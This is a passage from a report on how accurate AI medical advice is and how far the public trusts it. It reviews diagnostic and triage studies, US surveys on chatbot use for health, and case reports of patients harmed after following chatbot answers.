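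### Missing right advice and accepting wrong advice

Bean and colleagues' participants often failed to use correct suggestions, while the MIT researchers warn that people accept incorrect ones. The two findings are compatible because both can happen when people cannot tell good advice from bad. Suppose a chatbot offers one right and one wrong explanation for a headache, and the reader finds both convincing. The reader would rate both as highly trustworthy, as the MIT participants tended to do with GPT-3's better and weaker answers. If the reader then chose between them at random, they would pick the wrong explanation half the time.

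In Bean and colleagues' experiment, about 61% of the conditions in participants' final answers were not on the doctors' list, so participants gave many wrong explanations as well as missing right ones. Some of the wrong explanations must have been their own ideas, so the figure does not measure how often a chatbot misled them. At least two participants seemed to defer to the chatbot, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

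The two studies also gave people different tasks. The MIT participants read finished answers, while Bean and colleagues' participants had to supply the facts, read through a conversation and commit to an answer. A lot can go wrong in that process even for someone who trusts the chatbot completely, so these participants' failure to use good advice is not evidence that they distrusted the chatbot.

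Bean and colleagues' figures suggest that people missed good advice because they couldn't tell which suggestions were good, rather than because they distrusted AI. Persuading people to trust AI more would help if distrust were the problem, but people who can't tell good suggestions from bad would also accept more of the bad ones. Developers would probably help users more by making a chatbot ask better questions and rank its suggestions clearly than by making it sound surer of itself.

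Researchers need to know what people would have decided without the AI to separate the two kinds of error properly. A Chinese trial recorded this for members of the public. According to Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, participants first guessed the illness and the care it needed, then got help from either the LLM DeepSeek or a search engine. The registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists an enrolment of 6,360 people and a completion date of July 2025. With answers from before and after the advice, researchers can count both the mistakes people corrected because of the AI and the right answers they abandoned because of it.

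## How accurate AI medical advice is now

Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to hold for models newer than GPT-3. They are claiming both that lay readers still can't tell good medical answers from bad ones and that bad answers are still common enough to matter. They are less sure of the second claim, and acknowledge in the study's limitations that newer models may be inaccurate less often.

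Other researchers have tested newer models directly, without lay users. The failure rates they report range from below 5% to above 80%, largely because they set different tasks and counted different things as failures.

### Diagnosing emergency patients

Some of the best results come from a hospital in Boston. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026) compared an OpenAI model with two experienced physicians on the records of 76 emergency patients. The model and the physicians listed possible diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source, and counted a list as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

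At triage, when staff decide how urgently a new arrival needs care, the model diagnosed 67.1% of cases correctly (51 patients), compared with 55.3% (42) and 50.0% (38) for the two physicians, according to the clinical reference service epocrates. The lead is impressive given how little information was available, but the comparison covers two physicians at one hospital, and the model missed the diagnosis in a third of cases.

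The model's lead also shrank as more information came in. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), a preprint covering 79 cases, reports that the model was correct 79.7% of the time at admission, compared with 75.9% and 68.4% for the physicians. Smithsonian Magazine identifies the model as a preview version of o1, while the preprint names the full o1 for this experiment. Both versions date from late 2024, so the model was more than a year old when the paper came out in April 2026.

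The experiment tested diagnosis from notes that hospital staff had written. Patients who consult a chatbot at home have to decide what to mention, and the participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment often left out important details. Brodeur and colleagues point out that in emergencies, deciding where to send a patient and what to do first often matters more than the exact diagnosis. Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

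### General models and clinical tools

Newer general-purpose models have also outperformed AI tools built for clinicians. *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (Vishwanath, 2026), published in Nature Medicine in June, compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and a Claude model with OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini got 97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On open-ended health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and the two clinical tools just over 60%. The general models also did better on real questions from physicians, with 12 physicians rating the answers blind.

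The conversations came from OpenAI's HealthBench test, which may have favoured the company's own model. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describes a heated debate over the study and considers the effect on patients more important than which product wins. For overtrust, the ranking matters less than the high scores of models that anyone can use.

HealthBench gives a reply points for doing things that physicians have listed as part of a good reply, so its scores are not accuracy rates. On a harder version for professional tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and physicians' own answers scored 43.7, according to The Decoder. The physicians scored below 50 because they left out things that other physicians wanted to see, not because they were wrong more than half the time.

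OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated answers by GPT-5.5 Instant, the free ChatGPT model released in May 2026, above answers by other physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. The comparison covered 3,500 responses. OpenAI also monitors real conversations automatically, and found that the share of health responses with a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months.

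That is a large improvement, but how many errors remain depends on how many there were before. The same relative fall could take the share of responses with a problem from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%. The monitor may also miss mistakes that only a specialist would notice.

### Incomplete lists and false claims

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reached a much less favourable conclusion in JAMA Network Open in April 2026. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 standard cases from a medical manual, revealing each case in stages. Medical students scored the answers against the manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*.

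The models failed 80% to 100% of the time at differential diagnosis, or listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. They failed 9% to 39% of the time at naming the final diagnosis, according to the physician and newsletter writer Patel. The researchers concluded that LLMs "collapse prematurely into single answers", as quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The contrast with the emergency study is smaller than it looks. Brodeur and colleagues accepted any list that included the right disease or something very close. A list scored against a manual can presumably fail by leaving out other plausible diseases, even if it includes the one the patient has. An 80% failure rate on this measure therefore doesn't mean that 80% of patients would get a wrong diagnosis, though the omissions still matter to a doctor planning tests and to a patient whose illness was left out.

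A study in BMJ Open tested chatbots on questions closer to those the public asks. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues put ten questions on each of five topics (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance) to the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok then available. Experts found 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, with 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly so, according to HealthDay (2026).

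The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or unsuitable advice (Patient Safety Learning, 2026). The result therefore measures how chatbots cope with difficult or leading questions, and does not show that half of all health answers are this poor. But people who hold false beliefs about vaccines or cancer do ask leading questions, so the weakness affects real users. The chatbots did better on closed questions than on open ones.

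Models can also repeat a mistake that the user supplies. In a January 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health, Omar and colleagues inserted made-up medical claims into hospital discharge notes, fictional cases and social media posts. They sent a total of 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, some built for medicine, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. A model failed if it accepted the false claim or missed the faulty reasoning behind it. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that claims written in a doctor's style misled the models more easily than social media posts did.

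This experiment measured how often models accepted false information they were given, so its failure rate can't be compared with that of a model answering an ordinary question. It is most relevant to people who paste a letter or a test report into a chatbot and ask what it means. If the document contains an error, the chatbot may give a fluent explanation that treats the error as fact.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

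OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing whether it could judge how urgently people needed care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or sex, which gave 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department at once. The researchers recorded the underlying model as a version of GPT-5 mini.

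Three physicians had set the right level of urgency for each case. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (51.6%), the study's best-known result. It also recommended too much urgency in 64.8% of responses about patients who could have stayed at home, though it never advised them to go to the emergency department.

The 64 emergency responses came from only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each described with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In another 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department every time. The 51.6% figure is therefore good evidence of a problem with these asthma cases but weak evidence about emergencies in general.

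The failures were hard to spot because much of the reasoning was sound. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's answer mentioned a blood test that suggested the patient was not breathing well enough, but played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A lay reader would see an answer that took the test result into account and gave a sensible-sounding reason not to worry.

ChatGPT Health also reacted to details that should have mattered less. In borderline cases, its recommendation changed 13.3% of the time when the message mentioned that friends or family had downplayed the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. Most of the changed recommendations were still acceptable. More worryingly, a crisis helpline banner appeared for only four of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message included no test results,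 but in none when the message included normal results.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, repeated part of the test on six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used one version of each case and changed how the models received the question and gave their answer. For the four emergency descriptions, the share of responses with too little urgency varied widely:

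| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 20.8% |

Every free-text response that was counted as a failure had recommended seeing a doctor soon, often the same day, and many included advice on when to go to the emergency department instead. The scale had no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so advice to be seen the same day was scored as less urgent than it was. A physician who reviewed some of the responses also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

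This is a strong objection to treating 51.6% as ChatGPT Health's error rate, but it doesn't show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and only one physician checked the responses. Advice to go to hospital if a blood test is high also depends on whether the patient can do the test and understand the result.

### Results from the second half of 2026

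More recent tests have found lower error rates, although they cover narrow topics. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 150 responses, 50 of them to high-risk questions:

| Outcome | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
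|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Too little urgency, high-risk questions | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Named all warning signs, high-risk questions | 88% | 78% | 68% |

ChatGPT-5.5 did far better here than ChatGPT Health had with asthma in January. The cases and scoring were different, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to a better model. Even ChatGPT-5.5 made errors more often where they could do the most harm. Its 8% rate comes from four responses out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%.

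The choice of chatbot mattered in another November test. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers answers about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. Eight of the 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading. Four of those came from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none came from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. The researchers judged none of the 44 answers potentially harmful.

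Invented references remain a problem, at least in somewhat older models. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, an August 2026 test on a common skin condition, found that ChatGPT-5.2 invented between 18.2% and 50.0% of its references, depending on the group of questions, and DeepSeek invented between 10.0% and 58.3%. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so it invented none there. These figures are not error rates for the advice, because an answer can be medically correct and still cite a paper that doesn't exist.

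Companies have released newer models since these tests, so even the November results may overstate current error rates.

### Why the error rates differ so widely

The same model can do well or poorly on the same cases, depending on how it is tested. In another of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments, o1-preview listed the right diagnosis for 78.3% of 143 difficult published cases, but put it first for 52%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found a larger effect with an asthma case they had written. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered option, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words.

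The failure rate also depends on how serious an error must be to count. The rosacea paper cites work by Draelos and colleagues, who tested four older chatbots on patients' requests for advice. They found problems in 21.6% to 43.2% of the responses, but classed only 5% to 13% as unsafe.

Finally, researchers choose their questions for different reasons. Tiller and colleagues looked for weak spots, while the licensing exam covers what a new doctor should know. A chatbot's everyday error rate depends on how often people ask each kind of question. OpenAI is best placed to measure that rate because it can see the conversations, but it has a commercial interest in the result.

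### What fewer errors mean for overtrust

Lower error rates weaken the case that people trust AI medical advice too much overall. In the MIT study's second experiment, participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones valid. Suppose that readers accept a newer model's answers at the same rates, but that only 10 of every 100 are weak instead of GPT-3's 44:

| Out of 100 answers | GPT-3 | Newer model |
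|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted | 0.95 × 56 = 53 | 0.95 × 90 = 86 |
| Weak answers accepted | 0.87 × 44 = 38 | 0.87 × 10 = 9 |
| Weak share of accepted answers | 42% | 9% |

Out of 100 answers, readers of GPT-3 would accept about 91 when only 56 were good. Readers of the newer model would accept about 94 when 90 were good, so their trust would nearly match its accuracy, even though they were no better at judging answers. The newer model's 10 weak answers are only an illustration, and many of GPT-3's weak answers were not clearly wrong, but any large fall in errors brings trust closer to accuracy.

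The readers would still accept 87% of the weak answers, and the real figure could be higher with a better model. If a model recognises every stroke but misjudges a worsening asthma attack, its remaining mistakes are the ones that take the most medical knowledge to notice. Invented references could make those mistakes more convincing. In an earlier experiment, even physicians were much more likely to accept wrong advice when it came with a citation. Readers also have less reason to check a more accurate model. Someone who looks up every answer would find about one error in ten at a 10% error rate but one in a hundred at 1%, and most people would stop checking long before that.

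Newer models may offset some of this by asking for missing details or telling patients which changes in their condition mean they should go to hospital. None of these accuracy tests gave the answers to lay readers, so the results don't show whether they would notice and follow such advice. With a current model, the more serious risk is probably that readers will trust particular answers when they shouldn't. Someone who has good reason to trust a chatbot's explanation of a common illness may trust the chatbot just as much when deciding whether an asthma attack can wait until tomorrow.

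## What people say in surveys about trusting AI and doctors

A large minority of Americans now ask AI about their health, but most people still express far more confidence in doctors. The surveys and the MIT study measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though the study's participants preferred GPT-3's better answers to the doctors' replies. The surveys also differed from one another in what they measured.

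### How many people ask AI about health

In six recent US surveys, 16% to 34% of adults reported using AI for health. The polling company Gallup ran one alone (*Four Ways Americans Seek Medical Advice*) and another with the health organisation West Health (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). Pew Research Center reported two, in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* and the later *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. The health research organisation KFF ran the other two, published in March (KFF, 2026) and June (KFF, 2026).

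| Survey | Dates | Adults asked | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 20–26 November 2025 | Not given | Turning to AI for medical information or advice | 16% |
| Pew Research Center | 20–26 October 2025 | 5,111 | Getting health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| Raynes and Maese | 27 October–22 December 2025 | Over 5,500 | Using AI for health information or advice in the past 30 days | 25% |
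| KFF | 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 | Using AI for health information or advice at least monthly | 29% |
| KFF | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Using AI for physical or mental health in the past year | 32% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever using chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

The two Gallup surveys overlapped in time but produced different figures, 16% and 25%. The first listed AI among several possible sources, and people may have chosen only the ones they rely on. The second asked directly about AI, so people counted even if they had asked it only one question in the past month. West Health (2026) calculates that the 25% represents more than 66 million adults.

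Monthly use rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, according to KFF. The 2024 figure covers "AI chatbots" and the 2026 figure covers "AI tools or chatbots", so the broader wording may explain a little of the rise.

Percentages well above a third need a closer look. The detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026) show 55% using chatbots to get health information quickly, while the main report gives 28%, evidently because the first figure covers only chatbot users and the second covers all adults. Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026) reports a Harris Poll estimate much higher than those from the six surveys. Merck Manuals publishes medical reference works and promotes its own AI search tool.

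All these figures may miss some users. Search engines now often put an AI summary above their results, and KFF points out that people may read AI-generated health information without looking for it.

OpenAI's figures count people who use ChatGPT and don't measure trust or give a share of the population. The company has said that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, and its announcement of ChatGPT Health, quoted by Landrum and colleagues, mentioned "hundreds of millions of people asking health and wellness questions each week". These figures are compatible, since 40 million different people every day would make 280 million a week, or fewer if some asked on more than one day. "Wellness" presumably includes questions about diet and exercise that few people would take to a doctor.

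### Trust in AI and in doctors

In Gallup's November 2025 survey, 73% of adults said they turned to doctors or other professionals at a practice they regularly visit, and 16% said they turned to AI. Gallup asked where people go for advice, not whom they trust, and someone who trusts doctors may still ask a chatbot because they don't have a regular doctor.

Pew's survey of October 2025 comes closer to measuring trust, because people rated the accuracy of the information they got from each source:

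| Source | Extremely or very accurate | Not too or not at all accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare providers | 65% | 4% |
| Major health websites | 48% | 9% |
| AI chatbots | 18% | 23% |
| Social media | 7% | 47% |

Only people who used a source rated it. Nearly everyone gets information from healthcare providers, but chatbot users have chosen a newer source and probably think better of it than other people do. The gap between doctors and chatbots would probably be wider if everyone had rated both. Users rated chatbots better on other qualities. Pew Research Center reports that 48% of chatbot users found the information highly convenient to get and 41% found it highly easy to understand.

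People can find information useful without thinking it is very accurate. In June 2026, 47% of people who used chatbots for health found the information extremely or very helpful, and 48% found it somewhat helpful, according to Pew Research Center.

Surveys that asked users directly about trust got very different results. Raynes and Maese report that 33% of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health information, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly. In KFF's March survey, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information.

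The answer choices probably explain much of this difference. Gallup let people say that they neither trusted nor distrusted AI, while many people with mixed feelings could have chosen "a fair amount" in KFF's survey. If Gallup's neutral third had split evenly between trust and distrust, about 50% would have said they trusted AI, so the choices may not explain the whole gap.

Talker News' *Trust robots over doctors?* (2026) reports that only one in seven Americans trust chatbots as much as a doctor. The rest of the headline, "Many AI users already do", overstates this result, which is about equal trust rather than greater trust. Half of the 2,000 people surveyed were millennial parents, so the result is weak evidence about the whole population.

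### Confidence in spotting false information

In a May 2026 KFF survey, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from AI, and 80% when it came from a doctor or other healthcare provider. Among people who used AI for health at least monthly, 69% were confident about AI, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never.

The rating experiments give little support for that confidence, since the MIT participants accepted most of the low-accuracy answers. Regular users may have become better at spotting mistakes, or they may have seen many plausible answers without learning which were wrong.

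The 56% is easy to confuse with a 2024 KFF finding that 56% of adults were *not* confident they could tell true from false information from chatbots. Confidence may have grown since then, but the 2024 question covered chatbot information in general, while the later one covered only health information.

### Comfort with doctors who use AI

Trusting a chatbot at home is different from accepting AI in a clinic, where the doctor decides how to use it. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) commissioned a survey of 1,007 adults, conducted on 16–20 January 2026. Of the respondents, 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who believed AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%.

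The margin of error for the 2026 survey is 3.5 percentage points. If the 2024 survey was about as large, the margin for the change is about five points, so the ten-point fall in openness is unlikely to be due to chance. Ravi Tripathi, the hospital's chief health informatics officer, attributes the fall to the usual disappointment after the first excitement about a technology. KFF recorded a large rise in the use of AI for health during much the same period, but people can ask chatbots more questions while becoming more wary of AI in their own treatment.

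Later surveys seem to disagree about how comfortable patients are:

- In an October 2026 report by Pew, 60% of adults said they would feel uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment (*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*, 2026). The data come from a nationally representative panel, as Pasquini (2026), in *Methodology*, explains.
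- In a Gallup survey reported in November 2026, over half of adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, provided that a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*).

The difference in wording could account for most of the disagreement. A provider who "relied on" AI sounds like one who has stopped checking, whereas Gallup's question included a check. The same person could reasonably object to the first and accept the second. A research network's article, *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026), gives a still lower figure in the rest of its title: only one in four Americans are comfortable with their doctor using AI.

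Clinicians seem to underestimate how open patients are to AI. Yesil (2026) reports in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* that only 36% of primary care clinicians believe their patients are comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 percentage points lower than the share of patients who say they are. The gap is meaningful only if both groups had the same kind of oversight in mind.

In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026), 72% of adults said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care.

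### Age, insurance and experience with AI

Younger adults are much more likely than older ones to use chatbots for health. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 44% of adults under 30 did so, compared with 40% of those aged 30 to 49, 32% of those aged 50 to 64 and 17% of those 65 and older. The MIT study included only eight people aged 65 or older, so it provides little evidence about that age group.

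Age seems to matter less for trust once people use a chatbot. In Pew Research Center's earlier survey, similar shares of younger and older users considered the information accurate, though users under 50 were more likely to find it easy to understand (47%, compared with 31% of older users).

The evidence is mixed on whether uninsured people are more likely to use AI for health. Pew Research Center found that they were more likely to get health information from chatbots, even after accounting for age, income and other factors. KFF found no difference between insured and uninsured adults in the use of AI for physical health, but 30% of uninsured adults had used it for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults.

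Uninsured people also have less confidence in doctors. Pew Research Center reports that 47% of uninsured people who got health information from providers rated it highly accurate, compared with 67% of insured people. So some may turn to AI because they doubt what doctors tell them, and others because they can't afford to see one.

Among recent users with a household income below $24,000, 32% had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with $180,000 or more, according to Raynes and Maese. In KFF's March survey, 38% of users under 30 gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment as a major reason for using AI, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and older. Only 18% of all users in the KFF survey said a major reason was that they considered AI as reliable as a provider, and another 47% called this a minor reason.

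The largest differences in trust are between people with and without experience of AI. Trust in AI for health information was 69% among people who had used it for physical health and 18% among those who had not, in the same KFF survey. Weighting the two groups by size gives about a third of all adults:

0.29 × 69% + 0.71 × 18% ≈ 33%

In Pew's October 2025 survey, 45% of people who often got health information from chatbots rated it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who got it less often.

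These differences do not show that using AI makes people trust it. People who already trusted AI may have been more willing to try it, and those who got poor answers may have stopped using it. Surveys of the same people before and after they start using AI could distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the surveys and the MIT study seem to disagree

Survey questions name the source of the advice, so people's responses also reflect what they already think of doctors and AI. The MIT participants who rated medical answers without knowing the source had only the text to judge.

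In the MIT study, participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more than the doctors' answers when the source was hidden, but trusted the two about equally when both were labeled with their true source.

Survey respondents usually have a real doctor in mind, while the MIT experiment used doctors' hurried forum replies. So even a survey that found overwhelming trust in doctors would not contradict the MIT result.

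General distrust of AI may protect people less than the surveys suggest. Someone who tells a pollster that chatbots are unreliable can still find a particular answer convincing, as the MIT participants usually did with low-accuracy answers labelled "AI".

### Stated trust, behaviour and accuracy

People answering surveys may forget or misjudge what they did. In KFF's March survey, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health said they followed up with a doctor or other provider. The other 42% did not necessarily rely on AI too much, since many health questions don't need a doctor. For example, in the West Health–Gallup survey, 59% of recent users had asked about nutrition or exercise.

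According to Raynes and Maese, 14% of recent users said they skipped a doctor's visit because of what AI told them, which the two project to about 14 million adults. But West Health estimates that there are 66 million users, and 14% of that is only about 9 million. A total of 14 million would require 100 million recent users, so the published figures are inconsistent unless they are based on different definitions of a user.

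Raynes and Maese conclude that many people make health decisions based on AI information without full confidence in it. That is plausible, given that only 4% of recent users trust the information strongly. But the 14% who skipped a visit could all be among the 33% who trust it at least somewhat. Researchers would need to report the trust ratings of those who skipped a visit to show how closely trust and behaviour are related. Trust and behaviour did not always match in the decision experiments, where physicians' stated views of an AI's reliability did not predict how closely they followed its labels.

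Ohio State Wexner Medical Center reports that 51% of adults used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. This is very unlikely to mean half of all adults, because the other surveys found that only about a third use AI for health at all. The 51% is more likely a share of AI users. Even then, if 70% of adults have used AI for any purpose, as Raynes and Maese found, it would be about 36% of all adults, slightly more than the share Pew found using AI for any health purpose.

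Surveys also cannot show whether people's trust is warranted. In the West Health–Gallup survey, 11% of recent users said that AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. Some of them may have been wrong, and other users may have received unsafe advice without noticing. Someone with medical knowledge would have to read the answers to find out.

Tripathi put the share of inaccurate AI answers at 2%, but error rates in tests have varied widely with the model and the task. People's experience of "AI" also varies. In the West Health–Gallup survey, 61% of recent users had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 55% had used AI tools within web searches. Someone who uses both can only give an average impression when asked how much they trust AI, even if one deserves much more trust than the other.

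## Reported cases of harm and benefit

Some people have ended up in hospital after acting on a chatbot's medical advice, and others say they went to hospital in time because a chatbot told them to. The January 2026 articles about the MIT study cited two cases of harm: a man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide, and a Moroccan man who tied off what he took for a haemorrhoid. The sodium bromide case is much better documented.

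### The man who replaced chloride with bromide

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described the poisoning in a case report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The 60-year-old man had no psychiatric history. According to Dolan's *His psychosis was a mystery* (2025), he came to the emergency department of a Seattle hospital because he believed that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

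The man's chloride level appeared far too high in a blood test, which can happen because bromide registers as chloride in a common laboratory method. With help from poison control specialists, the doctors diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks with intravenous fluids and an antipsychotic drug, which he no longer needed when he went home.

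Once he felt better, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He decided to cut out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

Nobody knows exactly how ChatGPT answered him, because the doctors never had access to the conversation. He said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, and Eichenberger and colleagues think the answer probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They rightly argue that a medical expert would be very unlikely to suggest bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute,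 but their own question, as they report it, did not mention food.

Later accounts simplified the case. In an article on emergency-room cases, VICE reports that the man wanted to reduce salt and that ChatGPT told him to use sodium bromide instead. The case report supports neither claim. The difference matters because sodium bromide would be a chemically reasonable answer to a question about what can replace chloride, but an absurd answer to a question about eating less sodium.

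The blood test leaves no real doubt about the poisoning. ChatGPT's part is less certain, since the man had planned the experiment himself and gave the only account of the conversation while recovering from psychosis. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that a spokesperson also said the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

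### The man who tied off a wart

According to VICE, the Moroccan man asked ChatGPT about a cauliflower-like growth near his anus, which was a 3-centimetre genital wart. ChatGPT mentioned haemorrhoids and suggested elastic ligation, in which a rubber band cuts off the blood supply to a swollen vein. He tried this on himself with a thread and arrived at hospital in agony.

VICE names the medical journals behind two other cases in the article but gives none for this one, and it does not quote the conversation. ChatGPT may have encouraged the man to try elastic ligation at home, or it may only have listed it as something a clinic could offer, since it is a standard treatment for haemorrhoids when a doctor does it. The wrong diagnosis is also hard to judge. "Cauliflower-like" is a textbook description of a genital wart, so ChatGPT made a bad mistake if the man used that word, but his doctors may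 have supplied it afterwards.

### Cases in which the question is known

A Swiss case is more informative because the doctors obtained part of the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, describe a 63-year-old man who had episodes of double vision after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who had done the procedure called the symptoms harmless after-effects, but told him to contact a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they came back.

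When the symptoms came back, the patient asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether visual disturbances were possible after the procedure. He already suspected a stroke and hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. ChatGPT answered that they were possible and usually passed quickly, and that he should inform his doctor. He stayed at home, and called an ambulance about 24 hours later when the double vision returned a third time. The doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that can precede a stroke. He went home after two days with no lasting damage.

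The report's title oversimplifies by blaming ChatGPT for the delay. A doctor had already reassured the man and told him what to do if the symptoms returned. ChatGPT's mistake was to leave out the one explanation that made the question urgent. When Saenger and colleagues asked whether the disturbances could be a stroke, ChatGPT said that they could and advised against delaying care. So the man could have got the right answer, but only by naming the illness he hoped to rule out. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, too, a chatbot's advice depended heavily on what people chose to mention.

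The patient stayed at home because of ChatGPT's answer. He later described it as precise and understandable, and the doctor's explanation as partly incomprehensible. Participants in the MIT study also found AI answers easier to understand than doctors' answers.

In a case from the ASH Image Bank, a collection run by the American Society of Hematology, a woman asked a chatbot for the strongest painkiller for nerve pain available without a prescription. It suggested metamizole, which she bought on holiday abroad and took daily for two months. She developed agranulocytosis, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. The chatbot's answer fitted her question and warned of rare side effects, but it did not name them or tell her what symptoms to look out for.

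Press reports also describe people whom ChatGPT wrongly reassured. Al-Sibai reports in *ChatGPT Told a Man His Symptoms Were Fine* that Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old Irish father, told the Daily Mail that ChatGPT had played down his severe sore throat. Doctors found stage-four cancer in his oesophagus months after he first asked ChatGPT about it. An earlier visit to a doctor would probably have led to an earlier diagnosis, but the cancer may already have been advanced when the sore throat began.

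### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 22 July 2026, the New York Times reported that Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Winters blames ChatGPT for a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism (a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs). Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* lists Tech Justice Law, the Social Media Victims Law Center and a law institute at Temple University as working with him.

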